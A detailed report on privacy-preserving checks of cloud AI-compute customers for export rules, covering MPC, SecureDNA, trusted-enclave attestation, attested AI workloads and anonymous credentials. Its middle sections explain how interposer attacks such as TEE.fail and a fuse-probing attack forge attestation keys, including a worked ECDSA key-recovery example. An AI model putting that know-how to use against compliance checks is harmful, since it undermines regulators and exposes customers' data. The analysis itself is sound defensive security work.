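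In 2017 the study covered 166,705 employees at 114 companies, roughly 16% of the workforce in Greater Boston. The computation is only addition, and the difficult part was helping nontechnical staff enter the right numbers. Mistakes are hard to correct because nobody can see that an individual figure has too many zeros. In a related project on spending with minority-owned businesses, one of nine companies entered a number too large for the software to handle. Cloud providers could make similar mistakes with their TPP, such as entering it in thousands, so the software should check each number's range before it accepts the shares.

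The study is still running. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that women earned 88 cents for every dollar men earned in 2025, up from 79 cents two years earlier. The council invites the companies and publishes the results, and the university maintains the system.

Massachusetts has since chosen the method for collecting the pay data that state law requires from employers with 100 or more employees. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* describes a statewide version in which an independent third party adds up the random numbers. This is a useful precedent for mandatory reporting without a custodian. But the state wants averages, which one employer's false figure would change little, whereas one false figure can reverse the answer in the data-centre example.

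### SecureDNA

Companies that make DNA to order have almost the same problem as a cloud provider with the bureau's watch list. They want to refuse orders for dangerous viruses and toxins, but their customers want to keep their designs secret, and a list that includes newly discovered threats should not be public. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system that uses oblivious evaluation to check orders against such a list.

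The DNA maker's software cuts an order into short pieces and obtains a keyed hash of each one with the help of several key servers, which never see the pieces. It then sends the hashes to a database that contains only hashes of dangerous sequences, and the database returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied". Shamir's method splits the key so that, for example, any three of five servers can apply it together. The system also replaces the key shares regularly, so an attacker would have to break into three servers between two replacements. An attacker who succeeded could hash all possible pieces and work out both the orders and the list of dangerous sequences. An attacker with fewer than three servers, whether semi-honest or malicious, would learn nothing about the key.

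Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 150,000 pieces of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made, totaling 67 million base pairs (the "letters" of DNA). The system would have denied 0.41% of the genes, all of them closely related to a listed hazard. The check usually took less time than loading a DNA maker's website. The prototype could screen 10 billion base pairs a year on servers that cost about $8,000.

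Two other features would be useful in a customer check. The database signs and dates a statement of how many pieces of DNA it compared and with which version of the list, and the DNA maker can keep this statement as evidence. A laboratory with permission to work on a listed virus can attach a digital exemption from its biosafety officer. Similarly, a Chinese company whose provider has an export licence could present a token that prevents a false alarm.

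The SecureDNA Foundation in Switzerland launched the system in late 2022. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, call the foundation the single root of trust because it generates the key, issues the certificates that identify participants and releases the software. Splitting the key protects against later break-ins, but not against a foundation that secretly keeps a copy. The reviewers also found a weakness in how the system's computers identified each other, which the developers have fixed. The cryptography had detailed security proofs, but they did not cover that part of the system. SecureDNA was operating at the time of the review, although DNA makers were not legally required to use it.

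Baum and colleagues assume that a DNA maker wants to avoid producing anything dangerous, but a cloud provider that earns millions from a customer may prefer not to know who is behind it. The provider could submit a harmless name in place of the real one and still receive a signed statement that the screening took place, because the key servers and the database cannot see which names they are checking. Preventing this would require the provider to prove in zero knowledge that the disguised names come from the customer table it has committed to.

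## Running the check inside attested hardware

Proofs and MPC protocols work well on short, tidy records, but a customer check starts with contracts, registers and logs. An enclave, a sealed-off area of a processor, can process those files as they are. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Enclaves separate the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from whoever controls the data, as Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Every major cloud company offered machines with this kind of isolation by 2025, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, so a regulator would not have to wait for new hardware.

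### From measurement to verdict

The bureau, or someone it appoints, writes the checking program, and the provider loads it onto a server. The processor hashes the program as it loads, and the resulting string is called the measurement.

Once running, the program creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a file with the public key, but only the program has the private key that decrypts it. The processor then produces an attestation report with the measurement, the version numbers of the chip's security software, an identifier of the chip and a field whose contents the program chooses. In that field, the program puts a random number that the bureau has just sent and a hash of its public key. Without the hash, the provider could show a genuine report and then hand out a key of its own. The random number stops the provider from reusing an old report.

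The chip signs the report with its attestation key. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes the certificates that let an outsider check this signature. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the chip's key, and that certificate leads back to a root key the manufacturer keeps. The bureau follows the signatures to the root, compares the measurement with the one it approved, and checks the patch level, which is the version of the chip's security software.

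AMD designed its signing keys to prevent a provider from lying about the patch level. Each chip contains a secret number, the root seed, which it hashes repeatedly to get the secret behind its signing key. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that the number of hashes is 255 minus the version number, so version 10 receives the result of 245 hashes and version 9 the result of 246. Version 10 can calculate version 9's secret with one more hash, but version 9 would have to reverse a hash to get version 10's. A provider that reinstalls an old, faulty version therefore cannot sign reports as the new one.

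The customers send their files only at this point. C first independently checks the report to make sure the program will not leak C's shareholder register, then encrypts the register with the program's public key. The provider passes the encrypted register to the program but cannot read it. The program decrypts the register, applies the rule, signs "yes" or "no" and deletes everything else.

The provider still controls when the program runs and which results leave the machine. It could run the program on several versions of its customer table and forward only the verdict it likes. To prevent this, the program should sign the table's root together with the verdict. The bureau can then compare the signed root with the one the provider has published.

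The whole chain of trust depends on the manufacturer. Sakurai notes that the manufacturer knows the attestation key or the secret behind it, so a dishonest employee could sign a report for a program that never ran, and a government might order the company to do so. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, which will reassure the bureau more than it will a customer from a listed country. Nvidia also earns money when data centres buy its chips, so it has an interest in customers passing the check. Nobody has accused these companies of forging reports, but a check that relies on them still requires some trust in a third party.

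### Ordinary code on whole files

In the four-customer example, the program could read C's shareholder agreements, trace ownership through a dozen holding companies and treat "Limited" and "Ltd" as the same word. It could verify the signature on an extract from a company register in less than a millisecond, while Wei and colleagues needed about 28 seconds to prove a similar check in RISC Zero. It could search D's job logs for signs of language-model training, or run an AI model that reads contracts. Then it would add up the figures and compare the sum with the limit.

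Most programs lose only a few per cent of their speed in a confidential virtual machine, according to Unmitigated Risk, whereas Solberg's proofs took at least 41 times as long as the computation they covered. The rule is also easier to change. If the bureau exempted weather forecasting, a programmer would add a few lines of code and the bureau would approve a new measurement, without anyone having to redesign a circuit or repeat a setup ceremony.

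An enclave also makes checks across several companies simple. The three providers with linked sites could send their figures to one enclave, which would add them up and return "above". The bureau could send its list of suspected front companies to the same enclave.

The detection rules could even stay secret, which was the sticking point for the Estonian tax board. The approved program would read them as encrypted data. Customers could not inspect the rules, but they could inspect the program and confirm that it releases at most one "yes" or "no" per day. A hostile rule could then leak at most one bit per day about their files.

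### What the bureau has to inspect

An attestation shows which program ran, but somebody has to read the source code to check that the program applies the export rule correctly. For SGX, that means reading one program, while for a virtual machine it also means reading the operating system and everything else in the image that the processor measures.

The measurement may still miss an attack that Shen and Qin cite, called BadAML, which uses tables that the host machine passes to a virtual machine at start-up. The measurement doesn't cover these tables, and a malicious host could use them to insert its own code into the virtual machine's operating system.

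The bureau also needs to connect the source code to the measurement. Compilers often add dates, file paths and other details to a program, so two people who compile the same source can get different files and different hashes. A reproducible build removes these differences. The bureau, C and a university can each compile the published code on their own computers, and all three should get the same measurement as the one in the attestation report. If the bureau instead took the expected measurement from the provider, it would not know whether the provider had run the published code.

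This work has held back attestation before. Business computers have long had a chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records measurements of the software that a machine starts. The blog Unmitigated Risk points out that nobody built a system for distributing the correct measurements, so the TPM could show what software had started but not whether it should be trusted. In an IDC survey that the blog cites, 84% of organisations named checking attestations as their top challenge. A single regulator with one small program has an easier job because it needs to publish only a short list of approved measurements.

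Apple keeps such a list for Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles some AI requests from its devices. The company publishes every production build in a public log, and the devices send data only to servers whose measurement appears there. A similar log would protect cloud customers from the bureau, which could otherwise approve a new version that secretly copies their files. The update policy should state who can approve a version and how long customers have to examine it before it receives their data.

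The policy also has to deal with flaws in the chips. If the bureau rejects the old patch level on the day a flaw becomes public, honest providers will fail the check until they have updated their servers. If it waits, dishonest providers can exploit the flaw. In 2022, the SGX.Fail research showed that Intel's own status service still counted vulnerable machines as trusted months after the flaws became public.

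### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

In the autumn of 2025, three attacks showed that someone with access to a server's memory slots can defeat most of these protections. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | Protections defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
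| WireTap | DDR4 | up to about $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, indirectly Nvidia's |

These attacks exploit how server chips encrypt memory. Writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers avoided this repetition but could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up that safeguard to protect up to 1 TB on servers, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail*.

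Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls when a switch is flipped (The Hacker News, 2025). The same team's earlier attack, BadRAM, used a memory module that misreported its size. Intel and AMD responded with fixes, and Intel (2026) describes a check for overlapping addresses that runs before the protections switch on. Battering RAM starts redirecting addresses only after that check is over. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to the motherboard and warns that the attack leaves no trace.

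WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, is a passive attack that extracts keys from SGX by recording memory traffic on DDR4 systems, as Underhill reports in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (2025). Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, puts the price of the interposers for WireTap and Battering RAM at $50 to $1,000. Both attacks target DDR4, the older type of memory, so a bureau could have avoided them by insisting on newer servers.

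That option disappeared within weeks, when the WireTap researchers and a colleague published TEE.fail, an attack that works on the DDR5 memory used in current machines. Intel's security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable server chips and the Xeon 6 as affected. An earlier study had estimated that such an attack setup would cost around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand measuring equipment.

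Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX and TDX, but the researchers could watch only one channel. So they changed the server's operating system to store the data they wanted on the module they were watching, and repeatedly emptied the processor's caches to force that data out to memory. This would be hard for an outside intruder, but a provider already has full control of the operating system on its own servers.

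### How a stolen key produces a valid attestation

Intel chips sign with ECDSA, a widely used signature method. For every signature, the signing program picks a fresh secret number k and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, the program splits k into short pieces and looks up a prepared result for each piece in a table. Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted form of each table entry, so they recognised an entry when the program read it and learned that piece of k.

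One known k is enough to calculate the private key. Let h be the hash of the signed message, d the private key, and r and s the two halves of the signature. The signer calculates

s = (h + r·d)/k

so anyone who knows k can rearrange this to

d = (s·k − h)/r

In the same field of 101 numbers, with h = 20, r = 7, d = 30 and k = 9, the signer gets s = 48. The attacker sees h, r and s, and the interposer supplies k. In this field, multiplying 48 by 9 gives 28, subtracting 20 leaves 8, and dividing by 7 gives 30, which is the private key d. The researchers needed to watch the real program produce only one signature.

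The researchers stole the Provisioning Certification Key, for which Intel issues a certificate. This key normally certifies the keys that sign attestation reports. With a copy, the researchers could certify their own keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. The machine they took it from had all of Intel's updates, so the forged reports also showed the best possible patch level.

In the data-centre example, the provider would steal the key from one of its own servers. It would then write a report with the approved measurement and a public key it had created. The bureau would follow the signatures back to Intel and find nothing wrong. C would encrypt its shareholder register with the provider's key, so the provider could read it, and the provider could sign "yes" for a total of 22.3 million TPP. A single theft would therefore expose customers' data and let the provider give the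 bureau a false answer. The forgeries against Groth16 were less harmful in one respect, because they produced false answers without exposing anyone's data.

AMD's design held up somewhat better because its attestation keys, unlike Intel's, do not pass through main memory. But the researchers still extracted signing keys from a program inside an AMD virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor, even though AMD had added Ciphertext Hiding to stop such attacks. The checking program's private key would face the same danger, and anyone who had it could read the customers' files and sign the verdict.

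The researchers bypassed the protections on Nvidia's graphics chips without touching the chips. These chips produce their own attestations, but a verifier relies on the processor's enclave to confirm which chips are attached to that processor. The researchers forged the processor's report and presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They then passed Nvidia's check while running AI workloads without protection.

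The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. AMD told it that the company planned no fix because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, and Intel also treats such attacks as out of scope. Intel told the researchers that an update could not change how its existing chips encrypt memory. Some Intel systems offer an integrity mode that stores a short check value with each piece of data. This mode detects altered data, but it does little against an attacker who only reads memory, because the same data at the same address still encrypts to the same output.

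### New attacks in 2026

The interposers require someone to open the server, but in May 2026 Shen and Qin published a software-only attack on AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. It obtains the root seed, which defeats the whole chain of hashes behind the patch level.

The attack starts with a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021 without technical details. The flaw is in the chip's permanent start-up code, in the part that decrypts the security software, and it lets the attacker run their own code on the chip's security processor. The seed for the signing key is stored in 256 fuses. Software cannot read them, but AMD had forgotten to stop it from writing to them. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back, so the attacker writes a 1 to one fuse, restarts the machine and looks at the signing key. If the key has changed, the fuse was a 0; otherwise it was already a 1. After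 256 restarts the attacker knows the seed and can sign a report for any version of the security software, including ones AMD has not released yet.

A provider could do this to its own server from a keyboard. Updates do not repair the damage, because the seed is permanent and the attacker already has it. Shen and Qin propose hardware changes for future chips. The sensible response for the bureau is to reject all reports from Milan processors.

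Other attacks from 2026 are easier to repair. StackWarp, published in January, lets the host interfere with a program inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine on AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. AMD has issued updates that raise the version number, so a bureau that checks this number can exclude unprotected machines.

TDXRay is more of a problem for anyone who wants an AI model to read contracts in an enclave. Researchers from the University of California, San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google reconstructed users' questions to a language model word for word from a TDX virtual machine. They did this without breaking any encryption, by watching which parts of the processor's cache the model used as it split the text into word fragments. A program that follows the same steps whatever the data contain would resist this attack, but language models and document readers rarely work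 that way.

### When the provider owns the machine

Intel and AMD do not promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) concludes that users therefore have to trust the machine's location. This is acceptable for a hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers. In a customer check, however, the party under suspicion controls access to the building. Schneier has replied to the manufacturers that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against.

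The provider may have a strong financial motive. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, D's 190 chips bring in about $3.3 million a year. The equipment for TEE.fail costs less than those chips bring in over three hours.

One remedy is to run the check at a host with no interest in the result, such as a university or a bank, that the provider and the bureau could agree on. Adding up four customers' figures and reading their files takes only one server, which can be anywhere. The host would handle only encrypted files, and its employees could read them only by attacking the server. This is an improvement on a custodian, whose employees read the files as part of their job. But the customers would have to trust that nobody at the host will accept a bribe to install an interposer, and the host would need guards, cameras and probably an auditor.

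A tamper-resistant device would reduce that dependence. Banks have long used hardware security modules, sealed computers that hold keys. IBM's 4758, from the late 1990s, erased its keys if someone opened the case, drilled through it or exposed it to extreme temperatures. Some models can run a customer's own programs and could handle a check on a short table. These devices are slow compared with a server, so thousands of pages of contracts would be hard for them to process. Somebody also has to install the program and look after the device, which was one reason the designers of the Danish auction decided against such hardware.

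Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware for regulation need not withstand every attack. It is enough if cheating costs more than compliance and leaves marks that an inspector can find later, as with the seals of the International Atomic Energy Agency. That is a reasonable standard, but cheap interposers make it harder to meet. Ansari expects commercial companies to attack mainly through software, and only better-equipped groups to attack physically. After TEE.fail, a cloud company with a soldering iron must also be considered capable of physical attacks. Battering RAM leaves no trace in the machine, so the marks would have to be on the seals or in the camera footage, and the bureau would have to send people to look at them.

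Several schemes add a statement about where a machine is located or who owns it. They mostly use the chip's unique identifier, which also appears in the manufacturer's certificate. If a provider forges an attestation report with a stolen Intel key, the report still carries the identifier of the chip the key came from, so a verifier that accepts only certain chips will reject keys from all others.

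| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | a cloud company registered with AMD | AMD |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | the owner | Intel |
| TEE Anchor | any organisation that manages machines | Intel, AMD, Arm |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | the data-centre operator, using a TPM | depends on the TPM link |
| Proof of Cloud | an alliance of independent organisations | several makers |

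*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes Intel's version as a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. *TEE Anchor* does the same for chips from several manufacturers and adds about 5 milliseconds to a check. The TPM's part of Data Center Execution Assurance takes longer, at 300 to 550 milliseconds, but is still fast enough for a customer check. *Mind the Gap*, a post from the group behind that scheme, describes it as combining two roots of trust, the chip manufacturer and the data-centre operator.

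This is a problem for the bureau because the operator is the company under examination. Its signature shows only that the server is somewhere the company can reach it. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who have access to the organisation's own machines. These endorsements become useful once the check runs at an independent host, because they stop the provider from passing off a server on its own premises as the host's.

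Proof of Cloud fits the problem better. Its members record where each chip is located, and adding a machine can involve a visit by witnesses, radio tags that reveal tampering and a majority vote. Sakurai criticises the cost of this procedure, which is somewhat fair for a company that runs thousands of servers, but the bureau would need only a few. The arrangement still relies on trust in an institution, in this case a committee that inspects buildings, but the committee never sees a customer's file.

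The bureau could also require the same program to run on both an Intel machine and an AMD machine, and accept a "yes" only if both signed it. A flaw in one maker's design would then not be enough to produce a false "yes". But TEE.fail works against both with much the same equipment, so the two machines should also be in different places and have different owners. This arrangement protects secrecy less well than a single enclave, because both machines hold a copy of every file and a thief can attack the weaker one.

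Combining enclaves with the other cryptographic tools avoids this trade-off. If the customers split their figures into shares and send them to MPC nodes in two enclaves, an attacker has to break into both to read anything. If the enclave also produces a zero-knowledge proof about the provider's committed table, a stolen key no longer lets anyone sign a false total, because the proof protects the result and the enclave only has to keep the files secret. Both techniques slow the check down and again require short, regular data, so they suit adding up the figures better than reading contracts.

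### One chip and a whole cluster

So far the enclave has processed files about the customers, but attestation could also report on the customers' machines. D claims to run only a recommender system. An enclave around D's workload could sign a measurement of the program actually running, which is evidence that no company register can provide.

The host cannot be a university in this case, because the workload runs on the rented chips in the provider's building. D and the provider both want the answer to be "recommender", and they could forge the report together.

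Scale is another obstacle. An attestation covers one machine and the chips attached to it. With eight chips to a server, D's 190 chips occupy 24 servers, and a report from one contains nothing about the other 23. The bureau would need a report from every server, protected links between them and a reason to believe the list of servers is complete. This is harder for a large training run, in which hundreds or thousands of chips work on a single model and constantly exchange intermediate results. If one machine outside the protected group can read or alter those results, the reports from the rest no longer describe the whole computation.

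Ansari has rated the readiness of these methods in two surveys of 20 mechanisms each. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, rates workload attestation on AI chips as "requires R&D", meaning the idea is plausible but lacks working prototypes. The survey rates attestation as "near-term" only where regulators build on what cloud companies already sell. *Beyond Training*, from September 2026, covers inference, the everyday use of a finished model, and rates attested inference as "near-term", at roughly two to three years. The hardware exists, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon do not offer attested inference through the interfaces their AI customers use.

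| Use of attestation | Rating | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Workloads on AI chips, to a regulator's standard | requires R&D | clusters, physical attacks |
| Extensions of commercial attestation | near-term | weaker protection against the owner |
| Inference inside an enclave | near-term | missing from the companies' AI services |

The better rating for inference makes sense because a finished model often fits on one server, while its training does not. The rating also depends on who might cheat. Against a company that runs the model itself and has the resources of a state, *Beyond Training* rates 17 of its 20 mechanisms inadequate and says the other three, including attested inference, offer partial protection. D could be such a company if a government backs its parent. Inference, like training, also becomes harder to attest when the model's work is spread over many untrusted machines.

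The ratings in *Beyond Training* are one researcher's judgments. A second person re-rated seven of the 20 mechanisms and agreed on five. The April survey's claim that Nvidia's protections do not work across several chips comes from an older source. Google announced protected machines with H100 chips for AI clusters in May 2025, and in March 2026 Nvidia published a design for whole data centres that releases a model's weights only after attestation succeeds. That design protects a model's owner from the data centre, but a regulator needs protection from both at once.

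Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, get around the size limit with a system called AFTune, which lets the main computation run at full speed on ordinary, unprotected chips. As it runs, AFTune divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps, and publishes hashes of each block's inputs and outputs. Later the customer picks some blocks at random, and an enclave on a normal processor repeats them and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. The model's weights never leave the provider's side, and no enclave has to hold the whole model.

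Spot checks catch large deceptions more easily than small ones. If a share f of the blocks is false and the enclave repeats n of them, the chance of finding at least one false block is about

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a tenth of the blocks are false, 44 spot checks have a 99% chance of finding one. If only one block in a thousand is false, the same chance requires about 4,600 checks. Jin and colleagues designed the system for customers who suspect their cloud company of cutting corners, and they assume that the enclave itself is secure. A bureau that used it on D would have to run the enclave at an independent host, and D might refuse to send its weights there. The checks would also cover only the blocks that D records, so they would miss any job run on machines that D never declares.

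## Who vouches for the facts that go into the check

Suppose customer C names a parent company in Dublin and conceals that a company in Shenzhen owns it. The provider then counts C as a customer from outside the listed countries, and the total comes to 10.3 million TPP instead of 19.3 million.

Zero-knowledge proofs, MPC and enclaves all protect the processing of the inputs, but none of them would catch a false input.

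The usual remedy is to require a signature on every input. An issuer, such as a company register or an identity verifier, checks a fact and signs it, and the bureau publishes a list of the issuers it accepts. The circuit, the MPC nodes or the enclave then rejects any entry without a valid signature. To submit a false fact, C would have to deceive or bribe an issuer instead of just filling in a form.

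### Possible issuers for each fact

| Fact | Possible issuer | What the issuer relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The customer exists | company register | the company's own filings |
| A person may act for the customer | identity verifier | a passport and the list of directors |
| Headquarters | issuer of legal entity identifiers | registers and company documents |
| Ultimate parent | issuer of legal entity identifiers, audit firm | consolidated accounts |
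| TPP | provider, with the customer's countersignature | the provider's allocation records |

The legal entity identifier (LEI), which Mandala used to tell companies apart, comes closest to what the export rule needs. Accredited organisations issue these codes and compare each company's details with official registers. Each record gives the headquarters address separately from the registered address. It can also name the ultimate parent, the highest company whose consolidated accounts include this one. But only a few million companies and funds have an LEI, and a company may leave out its parent for certain reasons, for example if the parent has not agreed to disclosure.

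Registers of beneficial owners list the people who ultimately own or control a company, usually those with more than 25%, but the export rule depends on where the top company has its headquarters. If a Canadian investor owned 60% of C through a company in Shenzhen, the register might show only the Canadian.

Even a true, signed fact can lead to a wrong entry. Morrison Foerster notes that US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. Address databases, however, usually give it its own country code. If the bureau's list contained only the code for mainland China, a parent company in Hong Kong would pass the check.

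A customer's TPP is the hardest figure to find an outside issuer for, because the provider's own software assigns the chips and meters them for billing. A countersignature from the customer helps unless it colludes with the provider, because the customer will object to paying for chips it does not have. The chips could report their own identifiers through attestation, but the provider controls the machines that would send the reports.

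### Proving one attribute without showing the rest

If only the provider may see the files, C can hand over its signed documents and the provider's circuit can check the signatures. This takes little time. *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (Frigo and shelat, 2024) reports that proving possession of three valid ECDSA signatures took 0.11 seconds on a server.

If C wants to hide its parent from the provider too, it needs an anonymous credential, an idea David Chaum introduced in 1985. An issuer signs a set of attributes, and the holder later proves one of them to a verifier without revealing the others. Frigo and shelat, of Google, built their system around the mobile driving licences that several US states issue.

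When a state issues such a licence, a secure chip in the phone holds a private key that never leaves the chip. The state adds a random number to each attribute, such as the name, the date of birth or the statement "over 18", and hashes the result. It then signs a document containing all the hashes, the phone's public key and the dates of validity.

When someone visits a website for adults, their phone can send this document, the "over 18" attribute and the attribute's random number. The website hashes the attribute, looks for the result in the document, and checks the dates and the state's signature. It also sends a fresh request for the phone's secure chip to sign, so a copy of the licence on another phone is useless. The website does not learn the date of birth, but the phone shows the same document on every visit, so two websites can recognise the same person. The state can also supply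 the person's name if a website sends it the document.

In the zero-knowledge version, the phone keeps the document and proves that it has one that would pass all these checks. The website sees only the state's public key, the name and value of the attribute, its own request and the time.

On a Pixel 6 Pro phone, producing this proof took 1.17 seconds and checking it took 0.68 seconds. Comparable earlier systems took 54 to 160 seconds and required a trusted setup, which Frigo and shelat's system does not need. Most of the time goes into hashing the document, which can be up to 2,231 bytes long. With a simple 183-byte format, the phone needed only 0.47 seconds, so a regulator designing a company credential from scratch would benefit from keeping it short.

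Crescent, a system by Microsoft researchers, has a different design and uses Groth16. According to a comparison by eid-privacy (2025), Crescent takes 20 to 140 seconds on a workstation to prepare each credential and about one second for each use after that. Its setup parameters take up to 1.1 GB.

C's credential would contain the country of its parent's headquarters, and C would prove only that this country is not on the list. C would probably also want to hide the issuer, because a signature from the Irish register would reveal some of what C is trying to hide. Frigo and shelat describe how the holder can prove that the signature comes from some issuer on an approved list without showing which one.

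### Cancelling a credential

A state may withdraw a licence, and C's parent may change, so the verifier needs a way to check whether the issuer has cancelled a credential. Issuers often publish a long list of ones and zeros, give each credential a position on it, and change the digit at that position to cancel the credential. But a verifier that knows the position can also use it to recognise the holder.

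The holder can avoid this by proving that the digit at a hidden position is still 0. If the issuer puts a million digits into a hash tree, the proof has to cover 20 levels of hashing. At the speed Frigo and shelat measured for SHA-256 on a phone, that would add roughly 0.65 seconds. They did not test this and left revocation to later work. Eid-privacy includes a revocation check in the 1.17 seconds, but the statement Frigo and shelat proved contains none.

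Issuers can also make credentials expire quickly. The sample licence in Frigo and shelat's paper is valid for 30 days. With such a credential, C's owners could sell the company to a Shenzhen group the day after the issuer signed the credential, and the provider could keep proving a total of 10.3 million TPP for four more weeks. A credential valid for one day would shorten this gap if the issuer heard about the sale.

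Copied credentials are a more serious problem. A verifier that suspects abuse cannot tell the issuer which credential to cancel, because the proofs do not identify it. *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023) lists large-scale revocation and the link to a phone's hardware among the weak points of older designs. Phones at least have a secure chip that ties the credential to one device, but a company has many employees and servers that may need its key, and C could deliberately let an affiliate use it.

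### Age checks in Europe

Age checks are the most advanced use of these credentials. Google released Frigo and shelat's software, Longfellow, as open source on 3 July 2025. Stapelberg (2025), in *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance*, linked the release to a partnership with Sparkasse, the German savings banks. A review the following month, Trail of Bits' *Google Longfellow* (2025), listed 13 issues, two of high severity. One of these was that the software did not check a circuit's identifier when it loaded the circuit. The reviewers also found that the signature circuit accepted intermediate points that do not lie on the elliptic curve, which resembles the Orchard flaw, but they left the severity of this issue open. Google has since corrected the high-severity issues, according to eid-privacy. On 2 September 2026, Google gave the library to an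 alliance under Linux Foundation Europe, as Shelat (2026) announced.

The European Commission has built an age-verification app, and its iPhone library, EU Digital Identity Wallet's *LongfellowZkp*, uses Google's code. The Commission declared the app technically ready on 15 April 2026 and started a pilot phase with member states, according to The Next Web's *The EU says its age verification app is ready* (2026). Two weeks later, it urged all member states to make the app available before the end of the year, according to Reuters' *EU urges fast rollout of age-verification app to protect minors online* (2026). Member states can offer it separately or as part of the European Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app for official documents.

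In September the European Commission proposed banning children under 13 from social media and using the EU's age-verification app to enforce the ban (CNA, *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work*, 2026). The proposal also covers app stores, games and AI services, and would make the wallet the long-term way to check ages (Burt, *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*, 2026).

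It is unclear how many people use any of this. Shelat's announcement gives no figure for Longfellow. PPC Land points out that the EU app depends on 27 national administrations and reaches only people who download and set it up. In August 2026, the zero-knowledge feature worked only in a demonstration version, not in the app ordinary users could install. The measurements on phones are therefore better evidence for customer checks than the rollout, which has not yet shown how the technology performs in daily use.

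That detail about the demonstration version comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group that opposes mandatory age checks of any kind. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets*, an article republished by Techdirt, Barnett (2026) argues that an issuer could track every use of a credential, and that a government could press the issuer to cut someone off from the internet. Barnett also cites a researcher who used a browser extension to make the EU app accept the same "over 18" token repeatedly.

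In an earlier article, EFF objected that zero-knowledge proofs do not stop websites from asking for more than they need or from collecting network addresses, and that people without official documents would be shut out. *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification*, by researchers at the browser company Brave, raises similar concerns about exclusion and central control.

Corby, who heads a trade association of age-check companies, replied that these are faults of particular systems and not of the proofs. A good design needs no single issuer and can keep issuers from learning where people use their credentials. Corby wants independent auditors to check each system against international standards.

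Corby is right about tracking in the zero-knowledge version. The phone makes the proof itself, and the design aims to keep the visitor anonymous even if the website and the issuer cooperate. Barnett's objection applies to systems without this feature. Lehmann explains that issuers in the EU wallet hand out batches of one-time credentials. Two websites then see different documents, but an issuer can still recognise its own document when a website shows it. *libZK* (Frigo, shelat and colleagues, 2026) quotes the wallet's technical framework, which calls zero-knowledge proofs "the only viable mitigation". Barnett has the better argument on government pressure, because an audit cannot stop a government from ordering an issuer to cancel a credential.

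Some of these concerns matter less for cloud customers, because the provider already knows C's network address and a company without a credential can still show its documents. But an issuer could cut C off from every provider at once by cancelling its credential, either by mistake or under pressure from a rival's government.

### Why ownership is harder than age

Age is an unusually easy fact to sign because one authority knows a person's date of birth, the date never changes, and once someone has turned 18, that remains true. Ownership is harder to sign because it changes and the evidence for it is spread across several countries.

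Suppose C is an Irish company that belongs to a Luxembourg holding company, which belongs to a Cayman Islands company, which belongs to the group in Shenzhen. C can present genuine signatures from the Irish and Luxembourg registers and claim that the chain ends there. Every signed fact is true, but the total is wrong by 9 million TPP. To show that a company is the ultimate parent, an issuer has to confirm that no other company owns it, and a register that only records what companies file can rarely do that.

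The registers also have gaps. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to its federal register. The EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to registers of beneficial owners in November 2022. Britain's company register did not require owners and directors to verify their identity until November 2025, nine years after it began listing the people who control companies. An honest, careful issuer can still miss a nominee, someone who holds shares on another's behalf. Even with complete records, lawyers may disagree about what counts as control.

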